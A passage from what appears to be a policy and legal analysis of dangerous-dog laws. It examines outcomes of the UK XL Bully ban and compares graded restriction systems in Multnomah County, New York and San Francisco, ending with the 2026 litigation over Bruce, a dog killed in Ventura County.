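Figures from other forces vary a good deal. *North Wales Police kennelling bill for banned-breed dogs more than doubled* (Deeside.com, 2026) reports that the force seized 27 suspected banned dogs in 2025. Owners gave up eight, and courts ordered five destroyed and gave six contingent orders. Devon & Cornwall Police (2026) recorded no court-ordered killings of suspected banned dogs between 2020 and 2025. Over those six years, owners there gave up 44 dogs, 25 of them in 2024, and 24 dogs got contingent orders. The Devon & Cornwall numbers are incomplete, because the force's table lists no outcome for most of the 121 dogs it seized in 2024.

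Nationally, police chiefs counted 848 dogs that owners surrendered after the ban came into force and vets then killed without any assessment of whether they were dangerous. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, collected a broader figure that includes dogs killed under court orders. *XL bully ban 'failing' dogs, RSPCA claims after surge in euthanasia* (Webb, 2025) reports that 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales killed 714 dogs seized as suspected banned types in 2024. Rescue centres cannot rehome XL Bullies, and members of the Association of Dogs and Cats Homes killed 693 dogs for legal reasons in 2024, up from 201 the year before.

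The safeguards in Flack and Fitzgerald did not protect the surrendered dogs, because a court can consider a muzzle only when it has a case before it. An owner is entitled to give up a dog, but one who doesn't know about contingent orders has not really chosen between the dog's death and a life under conditions. Police could easily address this by explaining the option before they accept a surrender.

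### What the wait costs

A dog whose owner contests the case often spends months in kennels. The average stay in North Wales rose from 22 days in 2020 to 128 in 2023, then fell to 76 in 2025. The peak came before keeping an XL Bully became an offence, so the ban cannot fully explain the rise. These averages may include dogs that went home quickly because they were not a banned type, in which case dogs waiting for a hearing probably stay longer than the average. At the end of 2024, Kent had 64 XL Bullies in kennels awaiting court.

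North Wales paid an average of £23.83 a day to keep each dog in 2025, so a 76-day stay cost about £1,800. The police chiefs' figure for England and Wales was higher, at £1,000 a month. Police spent £340,000 on vets' fees for the 848 surrendered dogs, or about £400 each. Forces therefore save money when an owner surrenders a dog early, although the figures don't show that officers push owners to do so.

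Jacques (2025), in *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban*, reported that police spending on kennels and vets for seized dogs had risen from £4 million in 2018 to more than £11 million, and that police chiefs expected it to reach £25 million by the end of April 2025. These figures include the cost of all seized dangerous dogs, not just those seized under the XL Bully ban. Kent spent just under £1 million in 2024 and nearly £1.4 million in 2025, although it seized slightly fewer dogs.

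Mark Hobrough, the chief constable who speaks for the police on dangerous dogs, asked the government for a way to settle simple cases without a court. He gave the example of someone who had taken on a puppy without realising it was an XL Bully. The four dogs in the magistrate's account look like good candidates, since the police and the court agreed about all of them. Letting more dogs wait at home would also help. Zeus waited at home for the sixteen months between the police visit and the appeal court's decision, and no trouble with the public was reported.

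### Are owners keeping to the conditions?

Defra's *XL Bully dogs* (2026), a reply from the environment department to a freedom of information request, reports that 55,837 XL Bullies in England and Wales had certificates by 22 January 2026, not counting dogs that had died or gone abroad. The register shows that many owners came forward, and the government has cited its size as a sign that owners are complying. But officials' first estimate was so inaccurate that nobody can say what share of all XL Bullies is registered, and police seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs in the first eight months of the ban.

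Neutering is the easiest condition to check, because owners have to send proof. Defra (2025) listed 44,245 dogs due for neutering by the end of June 2024, another 6,279 by the end of December 2024 and 5,785 by the end of June 2025. The two later deadlines applied to dogs under a year old when the ban began. By early 2026, the department had accepted confirmations for 6,813 of those 12,064 dogs, or 56%.

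The true share of young dogs neutered may be higher. The count seems to include only forms that arrived after June 2024, so it would miss young dogs neutered early, and some of the dogs will have died. Still, more than 5,000 young dogs have no confirmation in this count. It also leaves out the 44,245 older dogs, so the share of all exempted XL Bullies that have been neutered is unknown.

The government's guidance, *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, tells owners that their certificate is invalid if they missed the deadline and have sent no proof, and that they should contact the police. Defra's *XL Bully dog- neutering and withdrawals* (2025) put the number of registered dogs at 56,346 in June 2025. By the following January, the number had fallen by only about 500. If the department had been striking off every dog without proof, the fall should have been much larger.

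Insurance was even harder to monitor. In January 2025 the department had no record of any owner breaking the insurance condition, but a month earlier it had stopped requiring owners to send proof of insurance each year. The condition ended on 1 July 2026. The government explained in *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026) that the only available insurer had withdrawn and there was no suitable alternative. If ministers had kept the condition, even careful owners would have been unable to comply. Courts, including Dawson's, had previously taken lapses in insurance seriously.

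The same announcement added a condition that, from 1 November 2026, owners of exempted dogs of any banned type must not leave a child under 12 close to the dog in a home or other private place without an adult supervising. An owner who breaks the rule can lose the dog and face prosecution. The Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's agriculture department, DAERA (2026), introduced matching rules on the same date. In Scotland, anyone aged 16 or over counts as an adult under the rule.

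The new rule fills a gap, because an exempted dog needs no muzzle at home. It is also the hardest condition to enforce. A police officer may notice an unmuzzled dog in the street, as happened with Eddie, but will hardly ever see a child alone with a dog in a kitchen until something has gone wrong. The rule will probably mainly affect parents who read the guidance and take it seriously. Ministers could add it for every exempted dog at once, whereas a section 4A(4) order would have to go back to court to be changed.

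### Attacks since the ban

Recorded attacks have kept rising. The BBC's *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'* gives figures from 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales for offences in which an out-of-control dog injured a person or a guide dog.

| Year | Offences | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30,276 | +21% |
| 2024 | 31,276 | +3% |
| 2025 | 32,746 | +5% |

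Figures for individual forces can look quite different. Devon & Cornwall Police reported 968 such offences in 2023, 1,219 in 2024 (an increase of 26%) and 1,265 in 2025.

Hobrough said in January 2025 that the ban "has driven down the number of dog attacks", but The Independent reported in the same week that he had not yet seen evidence of a reduction. The national figures do not support the first statement, unless he meant that attacks would have risen faster without the ban. The ban may have had that effect, since growth slowed sharply in 2024, but growth might have slowed anyway after such a steep rise.

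These totals are a poor test of the ban because they cover dogs of every breed. If XL Bullies had caused a tenth of the offences in 2023 (an invented figure) and the ban had then halved that number, the total would have fallen by 5%, which one year's ordinary growth in offences could have hidden. Publicity about dangerous dogs may also have made people more willing to report bites. The ban was unlikely to work quickly because it left more than 55,000 of the dogs alive. Patrick O'Hara, who works with Hobrough on dangerous dogs, expected a "generational change" over the lifetime of a dog. He also could not rule out that breeders would get round the ban with dogs just too small to meet the legal definition.

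Fatal attacks were the reason for the ban, so deaths matter more to the case for it, but they are too rare for a change over a year or two to prove much. Two XL Bullies killed Esther Martin in February 2024, just after the ban took full effect. Devon and Cornwall recorded no deaths from these offences in 2023, 2024 or 2025, so its figures cannot show a fall.

Critics think the law wrongly focuses on breed. The RSPCA says it is failing both dogs and public safety, and Dogs Trust, another charity, wants rules for all breeds that target irresponsible breeders and owners. *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026) reports on a paper by Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, who argues that the law should concentrate on ownership, training and socialisation. In Anglia Ruskin University's *New study to examine nature of dog attacks in UK*, researchers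 saw little evidence that adding breeds to the banned list would by itself prevent attacks, and called for better records of how attacks happen. The university's later report, *Most dog attacks are preventable*, found that the circumstances of attacks vary and that many breeds are involved.

Many breeds bite, which is a good argument against relying on a ban alone. This ban could still be justified, because one type of dog could cause a small share of all bites and a large share of the deaths. To find out, the police would have to record the type of dog and the severity of the injury in each attack, then compare XL Bullies with other large dogs before and after 2024. They would also need to separate dogs with exemption certificates from illegal ones. If exempted dogs rarely attacked anyone in public but illegal ones often did, that would suggest that the muzzle and lead rules were working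 and that the problem was owners who had never registered their dogs. If exempted dogs were still attacking people at home, the rule about children would matter more than the rules for walking dogs in public.

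## Multnomah County and New York: graded orders in the United States

The United States has no national counterpart to the Dangerous Dogs Act. States, counties and cities write their own rules, and *Animal Control and Field Services Officers' Perspectives on Community Engagement*, an interview study, notes that even the definition of a dangerous dog varies greatly between them. Depending on where the owner lives, the authorities may kill a dog that bites, confine it, or require it to leave the area, which passes the risk to whichever community takes the dog in.

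Some American cities ban certain dog breeds, but many states no longer let them. In *Dog Bites*, a policy paper for the Animals and Society Institute, Bradley (2014) counted 18 states that forbid local breed laws. The usual alternative is a law based on what the individual dog has done. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes most of Portland, has a detailed law of this kind.

### Multnomah County's levels

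The county adopted its system in June 1986. Troutdale, a small city in the same county, explained its reasons for a similar change in *Ordinance No. 476-0*. After a series of attacks, the city decided that rules covering only "vicious" animals had not protected the public. The word was hard to apply, and officials could not restrict a dog until it had proved itself vicious.

The 2018 text of Multnomah County's animal code, *Chapter 13*, has four levels of "potentially dangerous" dog and a separate class of "dangerous" dog.

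| Classification | What the dog did | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Menaced, chased or threatened a person while at large | Outdoors and off the lead, a tether or fence must stop it reaching pavements and neighbours' land |
| Level 2 | Injured a domestic animal while at large | A secure enclosure whenever it is off the lead |
| Level 3 | Aggressively bit a person while not at large | A secure enclosure and warning signs at home; a muzzle and lead elsewhere |
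| Level 4 | Aggressively bit a person or killed an animal while at large, or repeated a Level 3 bite | The same as Level 3 |
| Dangerous | Seriously injured or killed a person, or served as a weapon in a crime | Death, or confinement in a licensed facility |

A dog is at large unless it is physically confined to its owner's property or on a lead of eight feet or less with a capable person. An aggressive bite breaks the skin and comes with other signs of attack, such as snarling, chasing or lunging. A secure enclosure can be a padlocked pen at least five feet high or a house whose doors latch properly. From Level 2 up, the county can also require liability insurance and a course in responsible ownership.

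The director of animal services has more discretion than the table shows. The director can decline to classify a dog if the victim was tormenting it or trespassing, or if there were other mitigating circumstances, and can also tighten or relax the restrictions on a particular dog.

A contingent destruction order spares a dog only if its owner keeps to the restrictions, whereas Multnomah County's restrictions on dogs at Levels 1 to 4 are not an alternative to destruction. An owner who breaks them faces a fine, and the county can impound the dog. The owner then has twenty days to show that the restrictions are in place. If the owner fails to do so, the dog becomes the county's property and the director may refuse to offer it for adoption, so a breach can still end in the dog's death. But the county avoids the problem that Merseyside Police had with Eddie, because its officers can take the dog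 first and the owner must then comply to get it back.

The code contains only one promise to give up an animal for killing, which anyone who licenses a wolf-hybrid must make in writing. The owner agrees to hand the animal over on demand if it bites a person or meets a rabid animal. The agreement lasts for the animal's life, or until the state approves a rabies vaccine for wolf-hybrids. With a British order under section 4A(4), by contrast, the owner does not accept the consequence in advance, and the condition does not lapse once the reason for it has gone.

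### When the county can kill a dog

Multnomah County can classify a dog that seriously injures someone as dangerous after a single incident, and it impounds the dog at once. If the owner asks to keep the dog, the director can spare its life, but only if it goes to a licensed facility. The pen there must be at least six feet high, have a double gate, and keep children from getting in or reaching through. The director can also bar the owner from keeping any dog in the county for a set period.

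When deciding whether to spare the dog, the director may consider whether it would be an unreasonable risk "if housed in a dangerous dog facility". This provision settles the question that the Court of Appeal left open in Dawson. The director may also consider whether the dog has passed a recognised temperament test and how likely it is to offend again.

The county has a better reason than a British court to rely on the enclosure, because an official must inspect the facility before licensing it and the licence lasts only a year. An inspector would notice if the owner had never built the fence, but would not find out from an annual visit if someone left the gate open at another time.

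The county must wait at least twenty days before killing the dog, and an appeal extends the wait. An owner who appeals while the county is holding the dog must pay a deposit towards the cost of the dog's care, which the county refunds if the owner wins.

### Lifting a classification

Dogs at Levels 1 and 2 can lose their classification after one year without another incident, and dogs at Levels 3 and 4 after two years. The owner must have followed all the restrictions and must provide a certificate of obedience training and, if the director asks, proof of neutering. Owners of dogs at Levels 3 and 4 must still keep them in a secure enclosure after the other restrictions end.

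The code describes this process as automatic, but *Dangerous and Potentially Dangerous Dogs*, a public page from Multnomah County Animal Services, tells owners to request it and pay a fee. The code also allows the county to lift some restrictions on dogs in the most serious class, without specifying a waiting period, but the page says these dogs cannot be declassified.

The prospect of release from the order gives an American owner a reason to comply other than fear of losing the dog. Neither kind of British contingent order offers anything similar.

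A year without an attack is weak evidence that the dog itself has become safe, though. If the restrictions never failed, the hypothetical dog in the risk formula would go one year without an attack 99.5% of the time and two years 99% of the time. A harmless dog would do hardly any better, so the county could not tell the two apart. A year with no attacks or violations is better evidence about the owner, who has shown that the restrictions can work in that household.

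Keeping the enclosure requirement for dogs at the higher levels is therefore a sensible precaution, since an enclosure stops a dog from roaming whether or not its temper has improved. Dropping the muzzle requirement is harder to justify. After two years, a Level 4 dog that bit a stranger can go for walks without a muzzle, even though nobody has seen in that time how it behaves unmuzzled among strangers.

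### What the county must prove about the owner

The county issued Alexandra Gross eight notices of infraction over attacks by her dogs. A hearings officer, who decides appeals against the director, upheld six and permanently suspended her ownership of one dog. She took the case to the state courts and argued that the county had not shown she was responsible.

The code makes it unlawful to "permit" a dog to behave in the ways that lead to a classification. In *Gross v. Multnomah County* (2020), the Oregon Court of Appeals agreed with Gross that this is not strict liability, meaning liability without any fault or conduct on the owner's part. The county has to show some human action or behaviour, a rule the court had set out in *Jimenez v. Multnomah Cnty. & Multnomah Cnty. Animal Servs.* (2019), in an opinion by Chief Judge Egan. Gross still lost, because the code defines "permit" to include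 careless and even inadvertent conduct, and the court held that the evidence was enough to infer that she had permitted the attacks.

The rule protects owners only from the fine. Even if the county cannot show that the owner permitted the behaviour, it must still classify the dog, and the owner must still build the enclosure and buy the muzzle. So Kayleigh Dawson, whom the English courts did not blame for Lightning's escape, would have avoided a fine in Multnomah County but would still have faced the restrictions.

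This division is sensible because a fine punishes the owner, and so should depend on what the owner did. The neighbours need the protection of an enclosure just as much if the dog escaped because the wind blew the gate open. British law separates punishment from protection less clearly, since a section 4A(4) order requires a conviction.

Animal People's *Bad dogs or bad dog laws?* (1995) quoted Gail O'Connell Babcock, who led a campaign against the county's programme, as complaining that the agency acted as "police, prosecutor, and judge". She wanted mediation before any contested hearing, a proper court if mediation failed, and more emphasis on training. She also thought the levels did not accurately identify the dogs that were a real hazard. In the 2018 code, the director still investigates, classifies the dog and sets its restrictions. The owner can appeal to the hearings officer and then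 to a court, but the restrictions apply in the meantime. The code also lets the director dismiss a notice if the victim confirms in writing that the owner has made amends, which is a small step towards mediation.

### The 1991 evaluation

The programme is better known than most because Oswald tried to measure its effect, in an evaluation published in the journal Anthrozoös in 1991. The evaluation compared how often the same dog was involved in another incident before and after the county introduced restrictions. According to Bradley, the figure fell from 25% to 7%.

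If the restrictions caused the whole fall, they stopped 18 of every 100 restricted dogs from offending again, or about one in every five or six. By comparison, Bradley cites a calculation that a city would have to remove 100,000 dogs of a targeted breed to be sure of preventing one hospital admission. The two figures measure different harms, since most repeat incidents put nobody in hospital, but they show why focusing on dogs that have already caused trouble is more efficient.

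Comparing one place before and after a change cannot show that the change caused the difference. The county might have altered how it recorded complaints, or neighbours might have reported fewer of them. Owners who knew that a second incident would cost them money had a new reason to settle privately with a victim. Bradley also does not say how long researchers followed either group of dogs, and dogs followed for five years have more chances to offend again than dogs followed for one.

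The mix of dogs could also have changed. Suppose that before the programme the county recorded 100 dogs that had bitten, and 25 of them bit again. Afterwards it recorded another 100 biters, 25 of which bit again, plus 250 dogs that had only chased somebody and never caused trouble again. The repeat rate would fall from 25% to 7% (25 out of 350) even though the programme had prevented no bites. Oswald may have compared similar groups of dogs, but a programme designed to catch dogs earlier will tend to bring in milder cases, so any evaluation has to count the biters separately.

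Bradley also reports that between 2004 and 2011, calls in the county about bites and loose aggressive dogs fell by about 39%, and reported bites fell by about 25%. These figures are totals for all dogs, not counts of repeat incidents, and they begin eighteen years after the county adopted its levels. Bites were also falling elsewhere. Bradley reports that the rate at which Americans went to emergency departments with dog bites was about 14% lower in 2003–2012 than in the 1990s, and that the figures for children fell by 23% between 2001 and 2012. The county may have done somewhat better than the country, but the programme is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

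The county calls the programme very successful. It reports, without giving figures, that the overwhelming majority of owners comply and that most classified dogs have no further incidents. But if Oswald's starting figure was right, three-quarters of the dogs had no further incident before there were any restrictions, so most would probably have none even if the programme had no effect.

Bradley is not a neutral source. She works for the National Canine Research Council, which paid for the paper, and she argues throughout for regulating individual dogs rather than breeds. She is nevertheless sceptical of Multnomah's attempt to identify dangerous dogs before they bite. In one study she cites, 41% of dogs had growled, snarled or snapped at someone they knew, and 15% had bitten, but fewer than a tenth of those bites caused an injury. A law covering every dog that had ever threatened anyone would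 therefore apply to two-fifths of all dogs, more than nine in ten of which would never injure a person.

That is a fair objection to a broad definition of danger, but it has less force against Level 1. The county classifies a dog at Level 1 only if it threatens somebody while loose, not if it growls over its dinner. Being loose is also evidence that its owner does not keep it in. The restriction is mild, since the owner only has to stop the dog from getting out. Still, visiting Level 1 households takes time that officers could spend on dogs that have bitten, and the United States has only about 14,000 animal control officers, one for every 5,900 dogs.

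Multnomah County would be a good place for a study that starts with the orders, because every classified dog has a microchip, a photograph and a recorded level. For now, there is some evidence from the Dutch files on confiscated dogs, where Van Herwijnen and colleagues found that only 14% of owners reacted cooperatively after their dog had bitten. Warnings and fences depend on cooperation, so a graded system seems likely to miss owners who don't cooperate.

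### New York's section 123

New York's law has fewer steps than Multnomah's, and a judge decides from the start. The New York State Senate's *Dangerous dogs* (2024) gives the full text of the law, section 123 of the state's Agriculture and Markets Law. Anyone who witnesses an attack or a threatened attack can complain to a local judge. If there is probable cause to believe the dog is dangerous, the judge orders its seizure. With or without a seizure, the judge must hold a hearing within five days.

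The person bringing the case must prove that the dog is dangerous. An attack does not count if it was justified, for instance because the dog was in pain, was protecting its household or puppies, or was responding to someone who had ever tormented it. The owner can call a behaviourist to testify about this.

If the judge finds the dog dangerous, two conditions are compulsory: neutering or spaying, and a microchip. The judge must then add at least one of the following:

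- an assessment by a behaviour expert, and whatever training the expert recommends
- secure confinement, which must not involve long periods on a chain
- a lead in public, held by someone aged 21 or over
- a muzzle in public
- liability insurance of up to $100,000

New York bans chaining a dog for long periods, so an owner there cannot promise to control a dog that way. This partly answers Lord Carloway's worry about the chained dog.

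The judge can order the dog's death or permanent confinement only if there is also an aggravating circumstance. There are three:

1. The dog attacked a person without justification and caused serious physical injury or death.
2. It had done so on a previous occasion, which showed a known vicious propensity.
3. It seriously injured or killed another animal without justification, and a court had already found it dangerous for injuring or killing a companion or farm animal in the past two years.

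Section 123 sets no penalty for an owner who leaves off the muzzle if nobody gets hurt. Once a court has found a dog dangerous, the penalties for a later attack are heavier than for the first. If the dog seriously injures someone through its owner's negligence, the owner can go to jail for up to ninety days. If it kills someone who was behaving peaceably, the owner commits a more serious offence, even if the dog escaped through no fault of the owner's. These penalties give owners a strong reason to comply, but the law acts on a breach only after it causes harm, much as it did with Yosser.

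### Killings that went too far

In March 2005, two pit bull terriers belonging to Wendy Loccisano attacked a neighbour's dog. The neighbour alleged that it was the third such incident. A court found both terriers dangerous and ordered their destruction. In *Cuozzo v Loccisano* (2007), the Appellate Term of the New York Supreme Court agreed that they were dangerous but struck out the destruction order because nobody had proved an aggravating circumstance. The terriers had not seriously injured a person, and their earlier aggression towards other dogs had not led to a formal finding.

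The judges replaced the order to kill the dogs with detailed conditions. Loccisano had to have the dogs neutered and microchipped within thirty days, muzzle them in public, and keep them in the house or in a locked pen at least six feet high and set in concrete. She had to submit the plans for the pen to the lower court, take out at least $75,000 of insurance and file proof of it every year. Unlike most owners under a section 4A(4) order, she had to keep submitting evidence, although nobody checked whether she muzzled the dogs.

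The case also shows a weakness in the third aggravating circumstance. A dog can attack several other dogs without qualifying for destruction if their owners never go to court, so its legal history depends on whether the neighbours complain.

*Town of Ogden v. Lavilla* (2020), reproduced on Animallaw.info, is a New York appeal about a dog called Brady, who had bitten someone. Before the hearing, the town judge said that if Brady was dangerous there were only "two options", death or permanent confinement. The Appellate Division, a higher state court, held that a judge can order either measure only if there is an aggravating circumstance, and even then can choose a milder order. It set aside the order to kill Brady and sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the injury was serious enough to be an aggravating circumstance and what measures would protect the public.

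This duty is firmer than the one in Flack because it comes from the statute's wording and the judge cannot order the dog killed unless the facts fit one of the three categories.

An owner still has to raise the right argument. In Workman v. Dumouchel (New York Courts, 2019), the Appellate Division upheld an order to kill a dog that had injured a child. The owner accepted that the dog was dangerous and argued only that the child's injuries were not serious, and the majority refused to consider points the owner had not raised. One judge, Troutman, dissented and thought the entire process had failed. The following year Troutman sat on the unanimous court that spared Brady for the time being, and its judgment quoted the Workman dissent on the limits of a judge's power to order a killing.

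### Who has to prove what

In England, the keeper bears the burden of proof once a dog has injured someone, whereas in New York the person complaining must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the dog is dangerous. That standard is much stricter than "more likely than not", so a New York court cannot order even a muzzle if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The English court has to predict what the dog would do, while the New York court mostly considers what it has already done: whether it attacked, whether it had a justification and how badly it hurt the victim. Witnesses and medical records can often prove those things clearly, so New York's higher standard of proof is easier to meet than it sounds.

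Basing the decision on past injuries makes it more predictable, but also more dependent on luck. In Brady's case, the court explained that an injury counts as serious disfigurement if a reasonable observer would find the victim's changed appearance distressing or objectionable, given where the injury is on the body. The victim's emotional trauma does not count. A dog might therefore be eligible for euthanasia if its bite scars a cheek but not if the same bite scars a calf, although the dog is equally likely to bite again.

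Under New York law, Lightning would probably not have been put down. No court had previously found him dangerous for attacking an animal, so unless the bite to the man's hand was serious, a judge could have ordered a muzzle, a lead and a secure pen, but not his death. He was already under similar conditions when he escaped. The New York rule protects dogs that such conditions could make safe, but it gives a judge little power to act on evidence that the conditions have failed until someone is badly hurt.

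### How hearings end in San Francisco

San Francisco leaves these decisions to hearing officers who work for the city. In 2018 its civil grand jury, a panel of residents who examine local government, reviewed the system in the San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *Our Lovable Pets* (2018). Its members listened to recordings of many of the previous year's hearings and attended others. The city held 146 in 2017, and they usually ended in one of five ways:

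1. The dog was not vicious and dangerous, and the owner could take it home.
2. The owner was the real problem, and the dog had to go to somebody else.
3. The dog was vicious and dangerous, but the officer held the decision "in abeyance" while it had training or proved its good behaviour.
4. The dog was vicious and dangerous, and could live under controls such as a muzzle, a lead, registration and a warning sign.
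5. The dog was beyond correction and had to die.

The jury did not count how many cases ended each way, so its report cannot show how often officers chose conditions over death.

It objected most to the third outcome, which city law did not provide for. While a decision was in abeyance, nobody could be sure whether the owner had to muzzle the dog. A contingent order leaves the finding of danger in place and suspends only the killing. San Francisco's officers were suspending the finding itself, and apparently the muzzle requirement with it, just when they were waiting to see how the dog behaved.

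Officers also sometimes imposed the full controls and promised to lift them if the dog completed its training and behaved well. City law did not provide for that either, but the jury thought it a reasonable compromise for borderline dogs. The distinction makes sense because the controls protect the public during the dog's trial period.

The hearings were informal, with unsworn witnesses and no transcript. A court had recently overturned one decision because the hearing officer had discussed the case privately with one side. An officer who can order a dog's death after such a hearing is open to much the same complaint Babcock made about Multnomah County.

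The system also depended on people reporting incidents. In 2001 two Presa Canarios killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her apartment building. The dogs had bitten before, but nobody had told animal control, so there had been no hearing at which an officer could have ordered muzzles.

Even the incidents that people did report were hard to study. The jury's main text mentions over 300 reports of dogs biting people in 2017, while an appendix lists 1,007 dog bites in the first eleven months of that year, without explaining the difference. Animal control was responsible for checking that owners followed their restrictions, but staff recorded visits and violations as free text, which the city could not easily turn into statistics. The jury wanted the city to publish a list of every dog with a current finding against it, including the date of an officer's last visit.

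## Bruce in Ventura County: contesting an order to kill

In 2026, Ventura County, California, killed a dog called Bruce even though a rescue centre had offered to take him. The case went from a county hearing to the US Supreme Court in less than five months. By the end, the lawyers were arguing more about who had the right to object to his death than about whether he was dangerous.

Bruce was a cross between a Great Pyrenees and a German Shepherd, about three years old and 100 pounds (45 kg) in weight. Claire Birgy had adopted him from the Santa Paula Animal Rescue Center in June 2023. ABC News' *Despite emergency appeal to Supreme Court, Bruce the dog euthanized in California* (2026) gives the county's account of three bites, all to people who were walking past him:

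- In February 2024 he bit a boy on the lips, leaving disfiguring cuts.
- In September 2025, while tied to a pole outside a pharmacy, he bit a man on the knee, chest and forearm. The man needed stitches.
- In November 2025 he bit a woman on the arm at her apartment complex. She needed surgery and skin grafts.

He also lunged at a fourth person and knocked them down. The county quarantined him after each of the first two bites, but the court papers mention no muzzle order or other lasting restriction.

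### California's rules on vicious dogs

California's *Food and Agricultural Code* defines a "vicious" dog as one that, unprovoked, aggressively kills or severely injures a person. An injury is severe if it tears muscle, leaves disfiguring cuts, or needs several stitches or corrective or cosmetic surgery. All three of Bruce's bites appear to meet that definition, so the county could probably have asked for restrictions in 2024.

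A dog that bites less severely, or repeatedly threatens people or attacks animals, is "potentially dangerous". It becomes "vicious" if it continues this behavior after the authorities have listed it as potentially dangerous, or if its owner breaks the restrictions. Neither label applies if the victim was tormenting the dog or trespassing. Counties can write their own rules, but the definitions in Ventura County Animal Services' *Nuisance Complaints* are almost identical to the state's.

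The authorities "may" destroy a vicious dog, but do not have to, if a hearing finds that its release "would create a significant threat to the public health, safety, and welfare". If they spare it, the court or hearing officer must impose conditions that protect the public. State law does not specify most of these conditions. A local ordinance with similar wording, published by eCode360 (2022), requires neutering, an inspected enclosure, warning signs and, away from home, a basket muzzle and a four-foot lead. The owner must also warn the post office and the utility companies. An owner who breaks a condition can be jailed for six months. In England, by contrast, Andrew Doyle committed no offence by walking Eddie without a muzzle.

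The state code does not define "release." A court could ask whether Bruce would be a threat if he went back to Birgy, or if he were kept permanently in a locked facility. Much the same problem arose in Dawson, but the answer matters more here because the rescuers were proposing the locked facility. The code also doesn't require a court to consider conditions before ordering a dog killed. But even New York's narrower law would probably have allowed Bruce's death because of the injuries.

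### From the county hearing to the Supreme Court

Bruce's family took him to the county shelter on 23 February 2026, after officers left a notice on their door. The main events after that were:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | A county hearing officer found Bruce vicious, ordered his death and banned Birgy and her former husband from keeping dogs for three years. |
| 15 April | A judge of the county's Superior Court heard the case afresh and also ordered Bruce's death. |
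| 15 May | A federal judge stopped the killing on the day the county had planned it. |
| 6 August | The federal judge lifted that stay. |
| 11–12 August | A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, twice refused to step in. |
| 12 August | The rescue centre and Birgy applied to the Supreme Court, and the county killed Bruce. |
| 13 August | Justice Elena Kagan denied the application. |

The Superior Court added to the confusion by telling the parties in writing that they could appeal against its April order. Birgy appealed, but under state law the decision of the court that rehears the case is final. The court then held that it had no power to hear the appeal, deleted its statement that the parties could appeal, and refused to delay the killing. The rescue centre also brought a separate case in the state courts, where a judge refused a temporary restraining order, according to Walter Clark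 Legal Group's *A Dog Named Bruce Case*.

By the morning of 12 August no court order protected Bruce, so the county did not have to wait for Kagan to rule on the application. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Bruce the Dog Euthanized Amid Legal Fight* (2026), the centre's lawyer, Dan Bolton, said he had told the county's lawyer about it by letter and telephone. In an earlier case, officials did wait for a ruling, and killed a dog called Taz minutes after Justice Antonin Scalia turned down an emergency petition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Refuses to Give Dog Its Day in 2-Year Legal Struggle*.

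The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Paula Animal Rescue Center, et al., Applicants v. Ventura County, California* (2026) gives no reason for Kagan's denial. Bruce was already dead by then, so the denial shows little about what she would have done a day earlier. The county had already kept him for more than five months, and keeping him another day would have been a very small burden.

### Why the federal court dismissed both claims

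The federal judge, Sherilyn Peace Garnett, dismissed the rescue centre's whole case and Birgy's claims against the county, for different reasons. *Emergency Application for an Immediate Administrative Stay and a Stay Pending Appeal* (Clark, 2026) reproduces the order in full.

Birgy had already lost in state court, and the Supreme Court is the only federal court that can review a state court's judgment. Lawyers call this rule the Rooker-Feldman doctrine. Birgy was asking Garnett to block the killing that the Superior Court had ordered, which amounted to a second appeal.

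That rule did not affect the rescue centre, because it had not been a party to the state case. But the centre still needed standing. A plaintiff has standing if the defendant caused a real or imminent injury to an interest that the law protects, and the court can remedy it. Caring about the dog is not enough. When the dispute is over property, a plaintiff needs only a "colorable", or plausible, interest in it, such as possession, control, title or a financial stake.

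The centre relied on its adoption agreement with Birgy. She had to tell the centre if she could no longer keep Bruce, give it time to find him a home, and contact it before having him put down. If she broke these terms, she forfeited him to the centre. Garnett read this as giving the centre an interest in Bruce only if something triggered it. The complaint did not show that anything had triggered it before the April judgment, and according to the complaint, Birgy still owned Bruce. The lawyers also had not produced the agreement or explained how Birgy was supposed to give notice or hand him back.

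In the application to the Supreme Court, Clark argued that Garnett had confused having a stake in the case with winning it. Clark said the question of whether the forfeiture clause had taken effect belonged to a later stage, and that federal rules allow plaintiffs to plead alternative accounts of ownership. This argument has some force, but the centre had had twelve weeks to produce the document its claim depended on. Garnett also said the centre had not shown it was likely to win even if it had standing.

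The weaker part of the ruling is that Garnett dismissed the centre without letting it correct the complaint, even though the parties had not properly argued about standing. The same order lifted the stay, so the centre could not count on Bruce being alive by the time it had fixed the problem.

### Who may argue for a dog

Anyone can complain about a dog in California, but only its owner or keeper has a right to notice of the hearing, and only they or the authority that brought the case can appeal. The dog is property, so the law treats its death mainly as something the state does to its owner. Birgy's lawsuit described her as "the Guardian of Canine Companion BRUCE", but the court considered her interest in him rather than his interest in staying alive.

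This works fairly well while the owner is willing and able to fight. Birgy had a lawyer at the April hearing, and her former husband had asked the county in March to give Bruce to a friend or return him to the rescue centre. But most owners of the XL Bullies seized in Kent gave up, and the process works badly when that happens because there may be nobody left with a recognised interest to contest the order. English law has a similar gap for prohibited dogs, as Bleu's case showed.

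The centre knew about Bruce, although Bolton complained that nobody had notified it of the proceedings. One of Bolton's own letters mentions a telephone call from the county to the centre after Bruce reached the shelter (Bolton, 2026). Jean Marie Webster, from the centre, attended the March hearing and spoke in a personal capacity. But the centre was not a party, so it could not call witnesses or appeal.

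Courts have good reasons to limit who can sue. Bruce had many supporters, and if each could start a case, an order might never take effect. A court could instead hear from anyone who makes a firm offer to take the dog, without giving them the right to appeal. Rescue centres could also write clearer contracts that return ownership to them as soon as an authority impounds the dog. That would give a centre a much stronger claim to standing than a duty to telephone.

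### Notice, a hearing, proof and an appeal

The Fourteenth Amendment protects owners by forbidding a state to take their property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due using the test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Mathews v. Eldridge. They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

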